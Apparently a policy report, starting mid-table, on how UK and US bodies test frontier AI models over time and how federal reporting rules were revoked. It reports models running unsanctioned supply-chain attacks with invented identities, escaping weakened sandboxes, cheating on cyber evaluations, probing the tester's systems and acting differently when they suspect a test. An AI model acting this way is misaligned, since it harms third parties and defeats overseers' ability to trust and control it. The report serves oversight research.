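| The agent tried to enter the parcel company's servers and failed | Nothing, unless a later serious incident makes the attempt relevant |

For the Hugging Face attack, the five days would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials, and ended on 25 July. The alert of 27 June belongs in the fourth row, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its staff had judged it a serious breach.

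## Government institutes' tests of successive models

Under the reporting laws in California and the EU, regulators usually learn of a problem only after the developer has noticed it and judged it reportable. Government institutes that test models themselves don't depend on that judgment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science and technology ministry, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

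An institute that releases no models has a better chance than a developer of holding a standard steady, because it has no launch date to meet and loses no revenue when a result is alarming. It also tests models from several companies, so it can spot a change that each company sees only in part. Its staff can still get used to bad results, and the best protection against that is a good record of past tests. A graph of results from every model tested shows a rise even to staff who are no longer alarmed by each new result.

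### What a longitudinal baseline needs

The institute has to include a fixed set of tasks in its tests of every model. These anchor tasks should stay secret, because the scores of a model trained on the answers can't be fairly compared with those of models that weren't.

An institute also has to record the test conditions, because a score depends on much more than the model. One condition is the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Another condition is the computing budget. In 2026 AISI showed that raising the usual cap on computing power changes both the scores and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

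Testers will keep improving their methods, so they need access to older models to tell how much of a higher score comes from the newer model. Suppose model A scored 40 per cent last year and model B scores 55 per cent this year with a better scaffold. If the institute reruns A with the new scaffold and gets 50 per cent, then 10 of the 15 points came from the scaffold and only 5 from the model. Once the developer has withdrawn A, the institute can't separate the two effects. AISI tests developers' models over an online connection, so it depends on the developers to keep old versions running. A model with downloadable weights would be a more durable reference, because the institute could keep its own copy.

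The institute has to publish its results, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether ministers ignored a warning. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

### The first two years of results

AISI published the Trends Report in December 2025. It draws on tests of more than 30 models, the latest released in October 2025.

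| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to someone early in a security career | Under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved by the best models (late 2025) |
| Length of cyber task that models finish half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40% worse (2022) | Up to 60% better (2025) |
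| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication (11 tasks) | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling at least every eight months. In biology, it found that non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

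The safeguards row is the least reliable because it compares only two systems. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on the systems and kinds of misuse chosen. For every system it tested, AISI found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, and more capable models were hardly any better defended than less capable ones.

Most of the other changes are so large that statistical doubts barely matter. But the report has gaps as a baseline. It doesn't identify models or companies, so readers can't use it to check a particular developer's claims. Many of its graphs track the best model so far, so they can't show a decline. For some older models, AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. AISI acknowledges that this makes the early models look better than they were and the progress since then look slower.

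### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In that first report, models still did badly on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker must work through in stages. AISI showed results for the first three stages of one nine-stage range, and models rarely succeeded on the second and third.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. In May, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was now doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

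AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never had. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

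AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the range had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version against a well-guarded company, but much better evidence of the change since Sol.

The range stopped being useful as a pass-or-fail test almost as soon as AISI built it. The institute had expected it to last "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent (0.78¹² is about 0.05), and a far stronger successor could not score higher. AISI can still use the range to compare models if it records time and cost, since a model that needed one hour and $5 would stand out.

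Replacing a solved test with a harder one can also cause drift. Officials who look only at the newest range will see models fail, then succeed, then fail again on the next one, and could conclude that the situation is stable. Results from the old ranges therefore belong in every report, even when every model solves them.

### Joint tests and borrowed access

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. AISI's publication list shows three joint evaluations since then: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in July 2026. The institutes tested the first two models before release. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

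These evaluations cover three developers over twenty months, and none tracks one developer's models across generations. Each is useful as a record of one point in time, but together they don't provide a baseline.

AISI has published estimates of how many months pass before a model with downloadable weights matches a closed model in cyber capability. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months by July 2026. Testers can keep measuring this gap after individual tests stop distinguishing between the models, because they can use any task that still does. The gap can't serve as an alarm by itself, because both groups of models could become far more dangerous while it stayed the same.

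The two institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 the network reported on a joint exercise in testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In February 2026 it published a discussion of areas of consensus and open questions, and in July 2026 it met in Seoul to continue work on best practice. All this work concerns methods. Shared methods would let countries check each other's results, which would make it harder for a single government to explain away an awkward trend. The network has not yet produced a series of scores that anyone could check.

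All of these tests depend on developers' cooperation. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Access can also be too short or too narrow to support a comparison. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. Apollo could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious model to compare with Astra, so it used GPT-5.5 instead for some measurements.

### Sixty attacks in 499 runs

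AISI tests what models choose to do as well as what they can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. It wanted to see whether Astra would stay inside the exercise or turn to supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole setting, so Astra could not harm anyone. AISI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

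According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and sometimes made honest contributions first to win their trust. It often asked for permission, but in some runs it went ahead after receiving only replies it recognised as automated.

When AISI reworded the instructions slightly to rule out the internet more explicitly, the count fell thirtyfold, to 2 in 500. Most differences between one model and the next are far smaller. If an institute reworded its instructions between models and kept no record of it, it could report a rise or fall that came from the wording rather than the models.

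The institute's own report, published on 28 September, gives a higher rate. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reports that Astra carried out full attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on a smaller set. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, clearer limits reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

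The same institute's tests of Astra produced rates of 12 and 29 per cent within a month. The scenarios, the scoring or the version of the model may have differed. If Astra's successor scores 20 per cent, OpenAI could call that an improvement on 29, while a critic could call it a deterioration from 12. The comparison with Sol is more reliable because both figures come from the same report.

AISI designed this simulation after several real incidents, including one of its own. Until the summer of 2026, it tested models with access to the open internet, under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". In 9 of 43 runs of one hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and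 no longer provides internet access by default.

AISI was right to make that change, but results from before and after it are not directly comparable. A model that scores lower on a cyber test in 2027 might be less capable, or it might have done worse because it lacked internet access. AISI could distinguish the two by rerunning a few older models under the new conditions.

### How many runs a comparison takes

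The 60 attacks in 499 runs are only a sample of what Astra would do if AISI ran the test forever. The observed rate *p* is 60 ÷ 499, or 12.0 per cent, and its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.120 × 0.880 ÷ 499) ≈ 1.46 percentage points.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 9 to 15 per cent.

Now suppose that the next model's true rate is 15 per cent, a rise of a quarter. The number of runs per model needed to detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is roughly

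*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 12 to 15 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2331 ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,000 runs per model. With 500 runs per model, the institute would detect the rise only about 28 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it would honestly report no significant change.

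An institute that is more concerned about missing a real rise than about false alarms can relax the first condition. If it tests only for increases and accepts a false alarm one time in ten, it needs about 1,200 runs. It should make that choice before it sees the results.

Keeping the old results helps more than running extra trials. If the rate rises by another quarter in the model after that, to 18.75 per cent, detecting the difference from the first model takes only about 440 runs per model, which AISI already does. It would probably miss each increase on its own but still detect the combined increase, as long as it had kept the first model's result and the test had stayed the same.

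These calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If the 500 runs were 50 scenarios repeated ten times each, with a correlation of 0.2 between repeats, they would provide about as much information as 180 independent runs (500 ÷ 2.8), and the interval would widen to 7–17 per cent. AISI accounts for this in the Trends Report by averaging the repeats of each task and counting each task as one observation.

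### Anthropic's own series

Developers can keep baselines too, with the advantages that they own the older models and can afford thousands of runs. One of Anthropic's tests places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where it can use credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

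A few dozen runs of each model would be enough to detect the fall from 39 to 3.3 per cent. By the formula above, confirming the difference between 3.3 and 3.1 per cent would take more than 120,000 runs per model, so it is fair to read the rate as level since Opus 5.5.

The three numbers come from one test of successive models, as a baseline should, unlike AISI's two figures for Astra. But Anthropic wrote the test, sells the models and can end the series at any time. If AISI ran the same scenarios once a year, readers would have a reason to trust favorable results in the series.

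### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a baseline unreliable even if every task and setting stays the same. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might behave well in tests but differently in use. A falling rate of misbehaviour is then as hard to interpret as Astra's perfect record on OpenAI's honeypots.

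Models are becoming more aware that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed this suspicion in 41.1 per cent of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7 per cent, with both models at the same effort level.

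Anthropic keeps a stricter series, which counts only cases in which a model internally treats the situation as a test and this shapes a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The rates were 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. With the models in that order, a rule that allowed each model's rate to be up to 20 per cent higher than the previous model's would never have triggered an alarm, although the rate rose by 34 per cent overall. cheema objects that Anthropic publishes how often awareness occurs but gives little idea of how far, or even in which direction, it changes the model's behaviour.

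If a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, excluding those runs would leave about 20 out of 500, too few to detect anything but a huge change. It would also mean excusing bad behaviour that deserves attention. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied AISI's own incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

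Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is a good rule against habituation, because testers could otherwise excuse bad behaviour in almost any run by saying the model knew it was being tested, and that excuse becomes easier to use with each new model. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test remains weak evidence, so a baseline can still raise an alarm but provides steadily less reassurance.

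Cheating similarly distorts capability scores, because a model that exploits a test's weaknesses looks more skilled than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It says its figures for cheating are lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's testing systems from an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

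### A level at which someone must speak

No institute appears to have a level of capability or misbehaviour at which it must raise an alarm, and the Trends Report sets none. In chemistry and biology, AISI also assesses models against "labs' own risk thresholds", so its judgement depends partly on documents the developers control. If a company raises its threshold, a model that AISI would previously have placed above it may fall below it, even though the test is the same.

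AISI raises alarms at its own discretion. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. No rule required this warning, which came almost three months after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved the range.

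There are reasons not to set a fixed alarm threshold. AISI misjudged how long its hardest range would last, so a threshold might have turned out trivial or irrelevant had it set one in 2024. Developers also provide their models for testing voluntarily, and a company might stop doing so if it expected a bad score to trigger a public warning.

Both objections are weaker against a duty to publish than against a duty to stop a release. AISI could announce in advance that if any model completes a named range without human help, it will publish the result within 30 days and send it to the responsible minister, who must reply publicly. Results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy would each have triggered that duty in 2026. Developers would still have some reason to withhold models they expected to succeed, so the arrangement would work better if they were required to give AISI access.

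## US federal oversight after a change of administration

For just under a year, the United States required AI developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Biden created the requirement by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Habituation had little to do with the change. Unlike companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which had loosened their own thresholds, the new administration removed one set by its predecessor.

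### The reporting rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or meant to. The term covers broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers
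- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication.

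The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. The government could therefore tell from these reports who was able to complete a reportable training run within about a month.

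These thresholds applied whether or not harm had occurred. The order required the Commerce Department to update them regularly, and the companies they covered could not change them.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The procedure had four steps:

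1. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned within six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about training, weights, security and test results, which the company would have to answer within 30 days.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one.
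4. A company with nothing more to report would have to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

Under the last step, a company could not stay silent about an incident that it decides doesn't qualify, as it can under SB 53.

Quarterly reports would have been too slow to warn of a single event. If the rule had applied in July 2026, OpenAI's routine notice would have been due two days after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face ended. Its answers to the bureau's questions might not have arrived until mid-August, weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. The rule was better suited to comparing test results across companies and years.

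### What the government learned, and what it stopped seeing

*Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published by the White House, reported that by October 2024 companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The department's own statement used the same words. Neither document gave the number of companies that had reported or the test results. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the computing threshold, so much of what it collected probably concerned plans.

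The bureau stopped taking comments on the proposed rule on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president. It seems never to have issued a final version. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, still lists the rule as proposed.

The revocation ended the continuing duty to report but did not undo everything. As SC Media noted, agencies had already met many of the order's deadlines, and NIST had published guidance and testing tools that anyone could still use.

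A final rule would have been harder to remove. It would have rested on the Defense Production Act, a statute that Trump could not revoke, and the department would normally have had to propose the repeal publicly and take comments on it. The new administration could still have stopped enforcing the rule, but it would have had to give reasons for repealing it.

If the quarterly rule had taken effect, seven rounds of notices would have been due between the revocation and December 2026. During that period, Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI first rated a model Critical. The government could still read system cards, and some developers voluntarily gave it access to their models. But it no longer had a right to six months' notice of the largest training runs or to test results on unreleased models.

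Outsiders can't use the answers to the 2024 survey as a baseline either, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

### The case for repeal

Biden issued the executive order on his own authority, without a vote in Congress, and Trump had campaigned on repealing it, so Trump had an equal right to revoke it.

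Critics also objected to its legal basis. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, questioned the use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War national defence law, for an order that was also partly a response to concern about discrimination and lost jobs. The bureau's proposed rule gave two reasons for asking about safety tests. The first was that manufacturers use AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, and the military could not rely on unpredictable models. This reason stretches the law somewhat. The second, that hostile groups might use AI to develop biological weapons or attack software, fits the law much better.

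Others thought the order would slow the industry down. The Washington Times (2025) quoted one critic who welcomed the repeal because most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster". This argument is weak for the reporting rule, which the bureau expected to take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. The bureau also found that every company above the thresholds was a well-resourced technology company, not one of the small companies that opponents of AI regulation often worry about (Congressional Research Service, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

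The new administration was therefore entitled to repeal the rule, and there were serious doubts about its legal basis. But Trump revoked all of Order 14110, which had directed more than a hundred actions, along with dozens of other Biden orders. He gave no reason specific to the reporting requirement.

### A voluntary replacement

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked sixteen months earlier.

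| | Order 14110 and the proposed rule | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a published computing threshold | Those that a classified test finds to have advanced cyber capabilities |
| What developers do | Report, by law | Give access, if they choose |
| When | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | For 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners |
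| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Mainly cyberattacks |
| If the results are alarming | No required response | No required response, and no licensing or preclearance |

A test of what a model can do measures the hazard more directly than a count of computing operations does. But because the test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether officials have raised the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models narrowly, or the review is too short.

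Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline of the order gave the government 90 days, and describes the final version as more favourable to industry. The final version's 30 days is still longer than METR had with GPT-5.

The government has also acted without a standing rule. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much stronger response than anything in either order. But a one-off decision sets no public threshold for the next model, so nobody can tell whether officials later allow something they previously stopped.

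The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate both sets of findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Until that happens, the next president can ignore the accord without having to revoke anything.

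### One institute under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change followed the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts find more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

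| | Late 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Centre of the whole government's testing of advanced models, with an emphasis on safety | Standards, innovation and national security |
| Basis in statute | None | None |
| Budget | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Leadership | A permanent director | An acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Developers | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access before and after release | Voluntary cooperation |
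| Publication | Published guidance and test reports | Has stopped publishing its research |

The institute survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110, the policy it was created to serve, and its budget did not fall. The largest changes were in its leadership and in what the public could see of its work.

In April 2026 the centre hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, in July, the same month as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Fall's resignation left federal AI oversight without a permanent head, as Stanciuc pointed out in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

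In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders could check only if the centre published its findings.

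The agreements with developers were limited from the start. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

Congress may give the centre a basis in law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" but withdrew an amendment proposing $100 million, along with another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

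### Britain's institute kept testing

Britain's AI Safety Institute also went through a change of government. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security and away from bias and free speech.

The government changed the institute's name and stated priorities, but the institute continued its tests. The simulations with Astra show that it still studies models that exceed their instructions.

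This did not depend on a statute, because the British institute has none. Money probably helped. According to the ABC News report, the American centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. But the British institute has not yet faced a hostile new government. Labour wanted the institute it inherited, while Trump came to office opposed to his predecessor's whole approach to AI.

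### Washington and the states

With no broad federal law, states wrote their own, and companies complained that the rules differed from state to state. Trump's allies in Congress first tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk and called for a proposed federal law that would override conflicting state laws. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress recommendations for a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

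A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states. The revocation of Order 14110 made it harder to argue that SB 53 conflicts with federal law, because it removed the federal reporting duty that most resembled California's.

Despite this federal pressure, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were both still law at the start of December 2026. SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Federal pressure may have encouraged New York's governor to settle on narrower wording when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but the industry was also lobbying for changes, and the two influences are hard to separate.

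Congress is the greater threat to the state laws, though it could perhaps also provide their best replacement. Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, have drafted a framework that would establish the federal centre in law and add provisions on frontier model safety, while overriding many state AI laws. A federal duty would apply across the country, and a later president could not revoke it by order. But weakening that one law would weaken the duty everywhere. At present, a developer may still have to report an event in one state when it falls outside another's definition of an incident, although New York's move towards California's wording has already reduced that protection.

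California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack might survive even a broad federal override, because the state brought it under general laws.

### California's next governor

A new governor takes office in California in January 2027. SB 53 is a statute, so the governor can't revoke it without the legislature. Only the state's attorney general, whom voters elect separately, can sue for penalties.

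The governor appoints the head of Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. A new head could interpret the law's definitions more broadly or more narrowly than the office did after the Hugging Face attack, without any change to the statute. The new governor will also be among the first to read Cal OES's annual summary. If it lists no incidents for 2026, the governor's response will be an early sign of whether any state officials think the definitions are too narrow.

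### What made provisions last

A reporting duty that companies would rather not have needs a statute, or at least a final rule, to survive a change of administration. The federal duty had a published threshold, compulsory answers and a legal power behind it, but it ended when the next president revoked the executive order that created it. Biden's officials took more than ten months to propose a permanent version and ran out of time to finalize it. They had also put the duty in an order with dozens of unrelated policies, so an opponent of any of those policies had a reason to revoke the whole order.

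Testing institutes have managed without statutes because others, including developers, wanted them. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Developers benefit from government tests, for example through expert findings and a sign of official approval, but gain little from filing quarterly reports. However, company support does not reliably protect a threshold. It is likely to be strongest for provisions that seldom inconvenience companies, and it could disappear when a test result delays a product.

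An institute needs dedicated money more to keep its results comparable over time than to stay open. The American centre stayed open on $10 million a year, but a body that small can't easily rerun old models whenever its methods change. Losing staff also makes comparison harder. Someone who arrives after two directors have left in four months may treat the current level of misbehaviour as the baseline because nobody who remembers a lower level is left.

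California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, so the figure still has legal force in one state although it no longer does at the federal level. NIST's guidance survived because it was public, while the companies' answers to the 2024 survey remained confidential. The bureau could have tried to preserve some of that information by publishing totals that identified no company, such as the number of training runs above the threshold and the share of red-team tests that found a dangerous capability. Those totals would still be available today, and the next administration to collect such reports could compare its own figures with them.
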